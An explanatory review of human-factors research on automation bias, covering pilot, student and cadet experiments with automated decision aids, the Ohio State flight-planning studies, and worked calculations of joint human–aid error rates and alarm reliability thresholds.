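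In the 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second crew member would help catch such errors. They had 144 students do the simulated flight task either alone or in pairs, and the pairs did no better. Across all conditions, people missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

If two people check independently and each misses 31% of the unannounced events, the average rate in this experiment, both will miss the same event only about 10% of the time. A pair should then miss about 0.6 of the six events. With 48 pairs and 48 people working alone, the experiment was large enough to reveal a drop of that size. No such drop appeared, so the members of a pair were evidently not checking independently. One reason may be that the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to work through, and only the pilot could press the buttons.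 Each member may also have left the checking to the other. Skitka reports that two-pilot crews in a related NASA simulation also showed automation bias, though no pilots worked alone for comparison.

### What people do before they accept wrong advice

People who follow wrong advice may have skipped the evidence, looked at only part of it, or looked at all of it and decided to believe the aid anyway. An error count does not distinguish these cases. The difference matters to a designer because making the evidence easier to reach may help someone who skipped it but will not help someone who saw it and discounted it.

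In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch separated these cases in two experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis, and the student had to identify the cause and order the right repair. Each tank level, flow rate and graph stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds. The researchers had worked out in advance which readings a student needed to verify each diagnosis, usually two to four, so they could tell from the log of clicks what each student had checked. The students had trained for several hours and passed a test, and the researchers had warned them to check every diagnosis.

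In the first experiment, 42 students worked with an aid and 14 without one. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 followed it. The fault was not hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 unaided students got it right. Of the 18 who followed the aid, seven had skipped at least some of the necessary readings, and the other 11 had opened all of them.

Students who rejected the diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because they had noticed that something did not fit, while those who accepted it spent the same time as usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who accepted it were still carrying out the checks but had stopped taking in what they saw, much as people in the earlier monitoring experiments looked straight at a gauge without noticing that it had moved.

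In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, then asked the student what the readings had been.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students who received the wrong diagnosis | 42 | 88 |
| Students who followed it | 18 | 11 |
| Skipped some or all of the necessary readings | 7 | 6 |
| Opened all of them but could not report correctly what they showed | not asked | 4 |
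| Opened all of them and knew that they contradicted the aid | not asked | 1 |
| Total who opened all of them | 11 | 5 |

Only one student knowingly went against the evidence, and he could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall the readings they had checked. People in these experiments more often failed to take in the evidence at all than weighed it and gave the computer too much credit. The word "bias" suggests the second of these.

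But the memory test is not conclusive. Three of the four students who could not report the readings said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, which is what the aid's diagnosis implied. They may never have registered the true value, or they may have seen it, dismissed it and then remembered a value that fitted their decision, as Mosier's pilots remembered cues that fitted theirs. The timing in the first experiment favours the first explanation, because a student who noticed a contradiction would probably have paused over it.

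The proportions may also differ elsewhere. In two earlier Berlin experiments, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of those who did had not checked it fully. Participants also checked less thoroughly when checking took more work. In the first 2012 experiment, students opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when two were enough, but completed only 91.1% of the necessary steps when they also had to intervene in the system to test the diagnosis. In a job where verification takes half an hour, skipped checks are likely to cause a larger share of the errors. But even a complete record of the evidence a person opened does not prove that they assessed it.

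### The 2010 model and its feedback loops

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey proposed that complacency and automation bias are largely the same process. Their model begins with "complacency potential", a person's tendency to pay less attention to a particular automated system. This tendency depends on the person's character and attitude to technology, and on features of the system such as how reliable and consistent it is and how much it does.

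Whether this tendency affects behaviour depends on circumstances such as competing tasks, workload and fatigue. If it does, the person skips information or processes it superficially, and so has an incomplete picture of the situation. This does no visible harm until the aid is wrong and the person makes an omission or commission error.

Each time someone checks the aid less and nothing goes wrong, they have a reason to check less next time. Psychologists call this learned carelessness. When the aid fails and the person notices, they become more careful.

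Researchers have tested some of these links much better than others. The monitoring experiments support the effects of constant reliability and competing tasks, but the evidence on attitudes is weak. Results conflict on whether it matters how much of the work the aid does. The first Berlin experiment compared an aid that only diagnosed the fault with one that also listed the actions to take and a third that also carried them out once the student agreed. In each group, between five and seven of the 14 students followed the wrong diagnosis, and the groups did not differ significantly. But Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001), as summarised by Manzey and colleagues, found that wrong advice about ice on an aircraft harmed pilots' decisions more when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified the type of icing.

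There is better evidence linking poor attention to commission errors, including skipped readings, the time spent on each reading and failures of recall. This evidence is still correlational because the experimenters did not directly control how much attention each student paid.

The second Berlin experiment tested the feedback loops. Half of the students received five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and the other half received 20. In each half, some students also received a wrong diagnosis at the start. If a run of correct advice makes people careless, the students who received 20 correct diagnoses should have made more errors than those who received five.

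A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students more likely to follow a wrong one. Among students with no early failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. The difference is not significant, and it is the opposite of what was predicted. Students trusted the aid more as it kept getting things right, but they still opened about the same share of the necessary readings. In the first experiment, students checked less over time, but they skipped only useful, nonessential readings, which looks more like learning to check efficiently than carelessness.

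Early failure had a much clearer effect. Students who saw the aid fail at the start opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. Two of the 44 students in this first group followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 in the other group. The first group gradually regained trust as the aid got more diagnoses right, but they kept checking just as carefully, which is further evidence that a person's stated trust is a poor guide to how well they check.

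Manzey and colleagues concluded that both loops operate, and that failures have the stronger effect. The trust results support this conclusion, but the checking results support only the effect of failures. Carelessness could take months or years to develop, though, and the longest sessions in this experiment contained two hours of work. The students also quickly found out when the aid was wrong, because a warning light stayed red after an incorrect repair. In many jobs, people who follow wrong advice find out long afterwards or never, so the failure cannot make them more careful.

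### Measuring the bias

A person who gives the same wrong answer as an aid may have been misled by it, or may have made the same mistake alone. The Berlin researchers dealt with this by giving the same fault to an unaided group. Another method is to ask each person for a judgement first, then show the advice and let them change their answer. A researcher can then calculate two rates:

- **Automation bias:** of the cases where the first answer was correct and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person switched to the wrong answer.
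- **Refusal of correct advice:** of the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was correct, the share in which the person kept the wrong answer.

Someone who ignored the aid completely would show no automation bias, but would also gain nothing from its correct advice.

With this method, people have already examined the evidence when the advice arrives, so they cannot use the advice in place of searching for evidence, which is the shortcut that Mosier and Skitka described. The method measures how readily people give up a judgement they have already made. It is likely to underestimate the errors they would make if the advice came first and they could skip the evidence.

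### West Point cadets and the general public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) used this method in *What is Human in Judgment?* to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. To make the groups comparable, they selected members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation, attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters described the source as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing, and randomized whether the recommendation was correct. They measured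 automation bias in the five easier rounds, where participants could see all the features they needed.

Cadets switched from a correct answer to match wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These percentages probably understate the bias in both groups, because the totals seem to include trials without wrong advice. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so about 524 of the cadets' trials should have had AI advice. That is close to the 516 reported, but the advice was correct in about half of those trials. The gap between the groups remained in a separate analysis that used only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for group differences, including age, sex and practice scores. The rates in that analysis were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

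The figures for refusing correct advice are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report rates of 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and conclude that people refuse correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. The cadets' rate represents 229 refusals, but only about 260 of their trials can have included correct advice, so they would have had to refuse it almost nine times in ten. They had classified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so correct advice should usually have agreed with their first answer. Many of the 229 trials counted as refusals were probably ones in which the cadet was already right and had nothing to change. If so, the study does not show how often either group refused advice that would have corrected a mistake.

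Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI help explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, though they acknowledge that their study cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, and they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested. The public responded about equally to both descriptions.

The cadets were also much better at the task. Members of the public got 52% of the practice aircraft right, about what they would get by guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow advice from a source they believe is competent, even if their guess happens to be right. The groups still differed after the statistical analysis adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

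AI tools also became much more familiar between the public's survey in 2022 and the cadets' in 2025. Neither survey could detect omission errors, because participants who received no recommendation had no chance to revise their answers.

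## How a poor suggestion shapes the user's own reasoning

A pilot can expose a false engine-fire warning by reading a few other instruments, but a plan is harder to check. There are many possible routes around a line of thunderstorms, and each balances fuel and time against comfort and safety differently. To judge a route that a computer suggests, the pilot has to think of alternatives and decide which facts matter. In the early 1990s, a group based at Ohio State University studied how seeing the computer's suggestion first affects that thinking.

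### Where brittleness comes from

*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) gives four reasons why an aid that usually works may fail badly in some situations. First, designers cannot foresee every situation it will face. The Royal Majesty's autopilot failed for this reason. Second, designers simplify on purpose when a fuller model of the task would cost too much, take too long or exceed the available technology. *Enroute Flight Planning* (Smith and McCoy, 1991) gives the example of a program that finds the route with the lowest fuel consumption but ignores the weather. Third, designers may anticipate a situation but wrongly predict how the program will behave in it. Fourth, someone may make a mistake in implementing a sound design.

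These causes affect users differently. A designer who deliberately simplified the program knows roughly where it will go wrong and can warn users, but no one can give a specific warning about an unforeseen situation. A programming mistake may cause errors even in routine cases.

The usual safeguard for all four is to leave the final decision to a person, who is supposed to recognise poor advice and reject it. Smith, McCoy and Layton call this the typical "safety valve", and their experiments tested how well it works.

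### The user as a filter

Others had doubted this safeguard before there was much evidence about it. In 1985 David Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies*, criticised a common way of building expert systems, programs that use specialists' knowledge to solve problems such as diagnosing a disease or a broken machine. Typically, the program asks the user for data and offers a solution, sometimes with an explanation, and the user accepts or overrides the solution. Woods argued that designers who concentrate on making the program usually right leave the user to collect data for it and filter out its poor solutions, with little part in working out the answer.

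Some designers treated users' reluctance to accept a program's answer as a separate problem to solve with other features. Woods cites a proposal to let physicians enter the facts they considered important, even if the program did not use them. He thought the reluctance was more often a sign that the designers had divided the work badly between the user and the program.

Woods's best-known objection concerns responsibility and authority. The user is responsible for the outcome and formally has the authority to override the program. But someone who can only accept or reject an answer, and who would face serious consequences for wrongly rejecting it, may never dare to. Other users do the opposite and find reasons to reject every answer. Woods pointed out that people who refer a problem to a human specialist generally hand over both authority and responsibility.

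A small calculation shows how the conflict works. Suppose a physician must choose between a program's diagnosis and their own, exactly one of which is right, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the program is wrong. On accuracy alone, the physician should override it. But suppose the hospital treats a mistake made against the computer's advice as twice as serious as one made by following it. The expected blame is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for overriding and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for following, so a physician who wants to avoid blame will follow advice that is probably wrong. In general, if a wrong override brings *k* times as much blame as a wrong acceptance, overriding is the safer choice only when the chance that the program is wrong exceeds

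*k* / (*k* + 1)

With *k* at 2, the physician must be more than 67% sure. With *k* at 9, it takes 90%.

Even a user with full authority must be able to tell good answers from bad ones. Woods noted that researchers knew very little about how well people do this, or how much expertise it takes. He separated two measurable things: how well a person distinguishes correct from incorrect solutions, and how much evidence the person demands before rejecting one. Better explanations might help people distinguish solutions, while changes in who is blamed for errors would mostly affect how much evidence they demand. Judging solutions also takes skill that people may lose when the program does the work, as Bainbridge had argued about manual control.

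A user could solve the problem independently and compare the two answers. Woods considered this a poor use of a person, because it makes the program and the user do the same job even though each may have information the other lacks. It may also be slow. He quotes an account of a program that laid out integrated circuits and sometimes stopped with five wires unconnected. The engineer who was supposed to finish the layout did not know why the program had placed anything where it had, and had to rethink the whole problem.

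Woods concluded that designers should judge a system by how accurate the person and program are when working together. He wanted computers to help people reach decisions, for example by critiquing a user's existing plan, rather than make or recommend solutions. His article is an argument about a hypothetical system, and its evidence on advice comes partly from studies of human advisers at university computer centres. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser took control, asked for specific facts and announced a solution, often to a problem that resembled the user's but wasn't the real one.

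Two years later, Emilie Roth, Kevin Bennett and Woods examined a real system in *Human Interaction with an "Intelligent" Machine* (1987). They observed technicians of varying experience using an expert system to find faults in an electromechanical device. The system's designers had made the technicians data gatherers. The program decided what to test, and the technician ran the test and reported the result.

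Technicians often had to go beyond the passive role the program was designed for. They ran into situations outside the program's competence, and had to interpret instructions that left out details and get the session back on course after errors. This took knowledge of the device and independent thought about the fault. Technicians who took an active part did better than those who simply followed the program's instructions. They may also have been more capable, so the comparison doesn't show that activity alone made the difference. But it does show that an aid designed for a passive user may still depend on the user taking an active part.

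### Thirty pilots and three designs

Randomly assigning people to designs can separate the effect of a design from the abilities of its users. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) used this method in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* with 30 pilots from eight major airlines, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The pilots used a desktop planning program with two screens. One showed a map with the current weather, a one-hour forecast and up to four routes. The other listed the fuel, flying time and turbulence for each route.

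Ten pilots used each of three designs:

- With sketching only, the pilot built a route by clicking on one navigation point after another. The computer filled in details such as fuel, arrival time and recommended altitudes.
- With suggestions on request, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- With automatic suggestions, the pilot had both of these tools, but the computer also displayed a route as soon as the case began. It chose one that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

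All three groups had access to the same weather data. After about 90 minutes of training, each pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made each choice. "Compared directions" means the pilot drew up specific routes on more than one side of the bad weather, or had the computer do so.

| | Sketching only | On request | Automatic |
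|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 1: compared directions | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2: went north, as the computer suggested | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 2: compared directions | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3: chose the computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: compared directions | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4: went north, as the computer suggested | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Case 4: compared directions | 6 | 5 | 9 |

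In Case 1, a solid line of storms blocked the way east from Portland, and all 30 pilots went north around it. Most pilots who could see a computer suggestion took it, and it passed close to the storm. Six of the ten who sketched their own routes stayed further north, and some explained that the storm might move or grow. The difference in final routes is statistically significant (p < 0.004), although the sample is small. Layton and colleagues considered both kinds of route reasonable, so the result shows that the design changed the pilots' choices but doesn't show that those choices were worse.

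### When the computer's suggestion helped

Case 2 favoured the computer. A pilot flying from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, could pass a line of storms on either side. The southern route was tempting because the storm there looked smaller, but it had headwinds, while the northern route had tailwinds. Four of the ten pilots who had only the sketching tool went south, on routes that used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer.

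Three pilots in that group never opened the wind map, so they did not realise that the southern route had strong headwinds. Seven of the ten pilots who could request a suggestion did not open the map either, yet nine of the ten went north. The computer's search had made up for what theirs had missed. Woods's proposed rule that programs should never recommend solutions would have removed this benefit.

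Sketching also took effort. In Case 3, two pilots in the sketching-only group each made six attempts at a route before settling on one. Another went around the eastern side of the storms, using 24% more fuel than a reasonable western route. Smith and McCoy thought the common advice to "keep the person in the loop" was of little use by itself, because people also make mistakes without help.

### Case 3: a route between two storms

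The researchers chose Case 3 because they knew the program would handle it badly. The flight had left Cheyenne, Wyoming, two minutes earlier for San Antonio, Texas. Thunderstorms were scattered over a wide area, with tops between 28,000 and 43,000 feet. The aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000 feet, and one of the tallest storms was directly in its path.

The computer proposed going west if a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, and east, between two large, severe storms, if the pilot allowed none. The automatic suggestion used the stricter settings, so the pilots who received it saw the eastern route first. That route met the limits only if the forecast was exactly right. The program treated the forecast as certain and ignored the chance that the two storms would grow and merge, as summer storms in Texas can. This simplification was deliberate, because the designers had no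 good way to make the program reason about uncertain weather.

Four of the ten pilots in the automatic group chose the eastern route, which the computer had suggested. Nine of the ten had drawn up at least one route in another direction, so these four did not accept the suggestion blindly. One pilot compared the suggestion with the original route before looking at any weather. He then sketched a route to the west and found moderate turbulence forecast for its last third, at altitudes up to 29,000 feet, so he rejected it and took the computer's route. Several others in the group also ruled out the western route on turbulence alone, thought of no other plausible option, and went back to the suggestion without asking what would happen if the forecast between the two storms was wrong.

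The turbulence on the western route was a drawback, but it didn't rule the route out. One pilot asked the computer for a route and received the eastern one, but he also sketched a western alternative and found moderate turbulence on it. He raised the altitude of that part of the flight to avoid the turbulence. After studying how the storms were developing, he chose the western route and said that he might have to change it later.

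The pilots who rejected the western route also tested it against the same forecast the computer had used. The computer had already picked the eastern route because no turbulence or rain was forecast there, so any comparison on those terms was likely to favour the eastern route. The hourly plots on the Royal Majesty had the same weakness.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the pilots to evaluate all the possible routes for each case, including those they had not explored. According to Smith and McCoy, all four pilots in the automatic group who had chosen the eastern route now called it a very poor choice. So they knew enough to reject it but had not applied that knowledge when they decided. The interview may have made the answer easier to see by setting the routes side by side, which would support the idea that the pilots had lacked a fair comparison more than expertise.

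One sketching-only pilot chose the eastern route with no suggestion from the computer. He planned one leg at a time, each time picking the one that seemed to keep him furthest from the nearest storm. He planned the first part of the flight from the forecast map when he should have used the current weather. The forecast showed storms south of Pueblo, Colorado, that were not there yet, so he turned east. A few legs later he was committed to the gap between the two severe storms, and he never compared the whole route with a western one. In the interview he too said that going west was clearly better.

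### How much the numbers can support

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer account of the pilot study, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one of the designs "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. If the choice of design had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise about 30% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups. Adding the on-request group makes the comparison seven pilots in 20 against one in ten, and a difference at least that large would still arise by chance about 21% of the time. If the true rates were 40% and 10%, researchers would need a little over 30 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

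The figure for the on-request group is less certain than it looks. In December 1991, with 27 of the 30 pilots tested, Smith and McCoy reported that none of the nine pilots in that group had chosen the poor route. Only one pilot was still to join the group, yet the published total is three, so the researchers must have changed how they classified some of the choices. They may at first have counted only the pilots who later disowned the route. The figure for the automatic group was four out of ten in both reports.

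The experiment is therefore much better evidence that a suggestion changes how people explore and compare plans than that it leads them to bad decisions. The differences in Case 1 are significant for both the routes chosen and the alternatives considered. In Case 3, the difference in how many pilots compared directions is also significant (p < 0.022). The claim that suggestions cause bad decisions rests on a few pilots in one case, supported by what they said as they worked.

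The fixed order of the cases allows another explanation. The pilots in the automatic group had already received two sensible suggestions before Case 3, which may have made them more willing to accept a third. The later Berlin experiments give some reason to doubt this, since a longer run of correct advice did not make students more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

In Case 4, the design made little difference. A single storm lay near Dallas, between Albuquerque and New Orleans. The northern route was three minutes shorter and used about 2% less fuel, but the storm was drifting towards it. Ten of the 30 pilots went south to be safe. In the groups that received a computer suggestion, this meant going against it. Layton and colleagues think the suggestion may have mattered less because there were few reasonable routes to search. When experts legitimately disagree about the answer, as they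 did here, agreement with a computer is a poor measure of error.

### Why "overreliance" explains too little

By the usual definition, the four pilots in Case 3 overrelied on the computer. Layton and colleagues did not dispute that something like this had happened, but they objected to using "overreliance" as an explanation and called such terms "rather shallow labels". A designer who learns only that pilots trusted the program too much would naturally tell them to trust it less, which would not have helped a pilot who was already examining alternatives and might have discouraged the pilots in Case 2 from taking a good suggestion. Dekker and Hollnagel later made a similar complaint about "complacency".

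Layton and colleagues traced how each design led pilots to look at particular information with a particular question in mind. Their clearest example comes from Case 1. A pilot sketching a route had to choose each navigation point, and at one place north of the storm had to either continue east or turn south towards the destination. To decide, the pilot had to look at a close-up of the map, which showed how near the southward leg came to the forecast storm. That raised the question of what would happen if the storm moved further than forecast. Pilots who received a complete route from the computer never had to make that choice. Most of them looked at the whole route on the national map, saw that it cleared the storm, and checked the fuel and arrival time.

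This account explains details that simple overreliance does not. In Case 3, more pilots in the automatic group compared directions than in either of the other groups, whereas pilots who were just deferring to the computer should have explored less. Their mistake lay in how they compared the routes. The account also explains how a pilot with no suggestion could end up on the same poor route, since he too rejected options on a single local criterion without comparing whole plans.

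The pilots in Case 3 took in relevant evidence, unlike most of the Berlin students who followed a wrong diagnosis. They found a real fact about the western route and gave it too much weight, but they did not examine the suggested route as closely. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a more recent paper on pilots' decisions to divert to another airport, describes recommendations as pushing pilots to reason backward from an answer. It proposes a system that helps pilots assess their surroundings throughout the flight, so that they are already thinking about their options when an emergency begins.

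But Layton and colleagues worked out much of their explanation after seeing the results. Before the experiment, they had predicted in general terms that pilots who received suggestions would think less about the forecast's uncertainty, but they had not realised that this would matter in Case 1. They acknowledged that, as designers, they had made the same oversight as the pilots in the automatic group. Their account is also flexible enough to fit opposite outcomes. Planning one leg at a time made pilots more cautious in Case 1, but it led a pilot between the storms in Case 3. An explanation that depends so heavily on the details of each case helps a designer only if it can predict what people will do in a new case.

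They therefore advised designers to draw up a wide range of scenarios, predict in detail how users would think through each one, and then test the system with real users to find what they had missed. For flight planning, they proposed that the computer show the best route in each direction, so that pilots would have to look at the weather to choose between them. It could also warn when a route ran too close to a developing storm. They cautioned that pilots might then focus on the displayed routes and overlook a better one, or fail to notice that all of them were poor.

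### Dispatchers

The group also ran the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who work on the ground preparing flight plans and helping crews change them (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*). The researchers wanted to know when and how the computer's suggestions influence dispatchers' planning, for better or worse.

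In a 1997 paper covering both the dispatchers and the 30 pilots, Smith, McCoy and Layton concluded that a suggestion that arrives early in a person's own evaluation of a problem can affect how they assess the situation and judge the alternatives. If the program's brittleness produces a poor suggestion, this influence can lead the person to a poor decision. Experiments with language models have since had similar results, which a later section describes.

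A suggestion's effect on assessment matters because it comes before the user chooses between plans. Someone who first sees the weather map with a route already drawn on it may look mainly at whether that route is clear and pay less attention to where the storms are going. Even if they later reject the route, that does not give them the view of the weather they would have formed without it.

Including dispatchers extends the finding to a second profession, one that does this kind of planning every day. The combined study is not an independent replication, because the same researchers ran both parts with the same program and cases. It also has only about 19 people for each design, too few to measure reliably how many more people a poor suggestion misleads.

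## What more reliable automation gains in routine work and loses when it fails

Most of the experiments so far counted the errors people made after an aid failed. To decide whether an aid is worth having, an employer also needs to know how often it fails and how much it helps when it works. A more reliable aid usually improves routine work, but it can leave people worse off when it does fail.

### The joint error rate

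Suppose a person must choose between two answers in each case, and an aid recommends one of them. The person can go wrong by accepting the advice when it is wrong or by rejecting it when it is right. Let *r* be the aid's reliability, *m* the chance that the person accepts wrong advice, and *w* the chance that the person rejects right advice. The aid is wrong in a share 1 − *r* of cases, so the joint error rate is

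*E* = (1 − *r*)*m* + *rw*

If there are more than two possible answers, someone who rejects wrong advice may still choose another wrong answer, and the true rate will be higher.

Take an invented example. A person working alone gets 10% of cases wrong. With the aid, the same person accepts 80% of its wrong advice and rejects 2% of its right advice. If the aid is right in 95% of cases, then

*E* = 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.059

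and errors fall from 10% to 5.9%. Now suppose that conditions change. A clinic might buy a new scanner, say, whose images differ from those the aid's designers worked with, so that the aid is right in only 70% of cases. If the person goes on treating its advice as before, then

*E* = 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.254

The person now makes about two and a half times as many errors as they would with no aid at all.

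The aid breaks even when *E* equals the person's unaided error rate, *u*. Solving for *r* gives

*r* = (*m* − *u*) / (*m* − *w*)

which is 0.70/0.78, or about 0.90, in this example. The person is also right 90% of the time when working alone. The two figures are close because someone who accepts nearly everything an aid recommends will be right about as often as the aid is.

Even with the new scanner, the aid could reduce errors overall. The overall error rate would stay below 10% as long as fewer than about 21% of cases came from that scanner. A manager who looked only at the overall rate would see an improvement and not know that patients scanned on the new scanner were worse off than before the clinic had the aid.

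At 95% reliability, the aid alone would make errors in 5% of cases, fewer than the 5.9% with a person checking it. The person corrects one wrong recommendation in every 100 cases but overturns nearly two right ones. By the same formula, with these values of *m* and *w*, the pair makes fewer errors than the aid alone only if the aid's reliability is below about 91%, and fewer than the person alone only if it is above about 90%. The pair therefore outperforms both only between those figures. If the person accepted 40% of wrong advice instead of 80%, the range would run from 79% to 97%.

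### When people and conditions change too

The example kept *m* at 0.8 regardless of the aid's accuracy. In practice, people who rarely see wrong advice may become more willing to accept it. The table shows what happens if the clinic switches to an aid that is right in 98% of cases under normal conditions, and the person comes to accept 95% of its wrong advice. In every row, the person rejects 2% of right advice.

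| Invented case | Reliability | Wrong advice accepted | Joint error rate | Unaided error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original aid, normal conditions | 95% | 80% | 5.9% | 10% |
| Original aid, changed conditions | 70% | 80% | 25.4% | 10% |
| Better aid, normal conditions | 98% | 95% | 3.9% | 10% |
| Better aid, changed conditions | 70% | 95% | 29.9% | 10% |
| Original aid, conditions that are harder for the person too | 70% | 80% | 25.4% | 25% |

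The better aid prevents two errors in every 100 routine cases. If conditions change and its reliability also falls to 70%, it adds four or five errors in every 100 cases. The clinic should probably still buy it if such changes are rare and a routine error does as much harm as one made after conditions change.

A more reliable aid can increase errors in routine work, but only if the person was already checking its advice well. Suppose reliability rises from 90% to 95%, halving the amount of wrong advice, but the person goes from accepting 30% of wrong advice to accepting 80%. If they also reject 2% of correct advice in both cases, the joint error rate rises from 4.8% to 5.9%. In the 1993 monitoring experiment, people and the computer together also did slightly better with the less reliable system.

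How long the harm lasts after conditions change depends on whether people notice. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people rely less on an aid as its reliability falls. But once reliability drops below about 75%, they may still rely on it when they would do better to ignore it. A warning light showed the Berlin students when their aid had been wrong, but a radiologist who misses a tumour may not find out for years.

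The last row of the table shows why the comparison must use the person's performance under the same conditions. Poor images are hard for both people and software to read. If the new scanner raised the person's unaided error rate to 25%, the failing aid would make almost no difference, and at 30% it would help. But someone who finds the images harder to read will probably also find the advice harder to judge. If that person accepted 90% of wrong advice and rejected 5% of right advice, the joint error rate would be 30.5%. So knowing that an aid's reliability has fallen isn't enough to decide whether to switch it off.

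### Two detectors in series

An alarm's reliability depends on how often it misses real faults and how often it sounds when there is none. These mistakes affect people differently, and a designer can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an alarm and its operator as two imperfect detectors in series. If the alarm detects a possible fault, it sounds, and the operator then examines the evidence and confirms or rejects the alarm.

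Designers usually set an alarm to give the best balance of detections and false alarms on its own. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting doesn't give the best results for the alarm and operator together, because how the operator responds to each alert depends on how many alerts there are and how much other work the operator has.

Another invented example shows why. A plant has ten faults in every 1,000 checks, and an operator who examines an alarm recognises a real fault 95% of the time. On a strict setting, the system catches eight faults and gives ten false alarms. On a sensitive setting, it catches 9.9 faults on average and gives 100 false alarms. An operator with time to examine every alarm will find 7.6 faults on the strict setting and 9.4 on the sensitive one. An operator with time for only 40 alarms will still find 7.6 on the strict setting but only 3.4 on the sensitive one, because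 40 is only about 36% of its 110 alarms.

By the usual measure, reliability, the strict alarm is better in both situations. It makes 12 mistakes in 1,000 checks, so it is right 98.8% of the time, compared with 90% for the sensitive alarm. Yet an operator with enough time finds more faults with the sensitive alarm. The operator looks only when the alarm sounds, so they can reject a false alarm if they have time to check it, but they won't find a fault that the alarm missed.

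The model also covers cases where the two detectors make related errors, as the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver and hourly plots did. An operator who confirms a temperature alarm by reading the sensor that triggered it will repeat the sensor's errors.

In an article on joint systems from the same year, Woods also concluded from this kind of model that an alarm strongly biased towards reporting a fault, or towards staying silent, quickly loses its value as evidence, even if it is a sensitive detector on its own. Woods therefore recommended that people weigh a machine's output as evidence rather than accept or reject it as a solution.

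### Does an aid have to be 70% reliable?

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon looked for a break-even point in 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored each comparison by whether the aid significantly improved performance, significantly harmed it or made no significant difference, then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aids' reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77. Designers have often repeated the result as a rule that an aid less than 70% reliable is worse than none.

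The US Federal Aviation Administration wanted to know if it could use the rule to judge whether a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough for controllers. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the agency with stricter methods. They dropped seven of the 16 studies, mostly because these lacked a usable comparison with unaided work, and added three others. They also measured the size of each effect, whereas Wickens and Dixon had recorded only its direction and whether it was significant.

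The new line crossed zero at 0.65, close to the original estimate, but with a confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.72. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how much the aids helped. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made people perform worse, and the same research group ran both, using very similar flight tasks. Without those two, Rein and colleagues could not have calculated a break-even point.

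Individual results also differed widely from the rule. In one laboratory study of visual search, an aid that was right 67% of the time helped people a lot. In a simulation of drone control, people did slightly worse with an aid that was right 80% of the time, though the difference was not significant. Certified air traffic controllers gained almost nothing from an aid at 67% and a moderate amount from one at 75%.

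The joint error formula gives a reason to expect this spread, because the break-even point depends on how often people accept wrong advice, how often they reject right advice, and how accurate they are alone. With the acceptance rates from the invented clinic, an aid would break even at 70% only for people who erred about 25% of the time on their own. For the students in the 1999 cockpit experiment, the calculated break-even point was about 80%. A threshold of 70% can describe an average of past experiments, but designers can't use it to determine whether a particular aid will help particular users.

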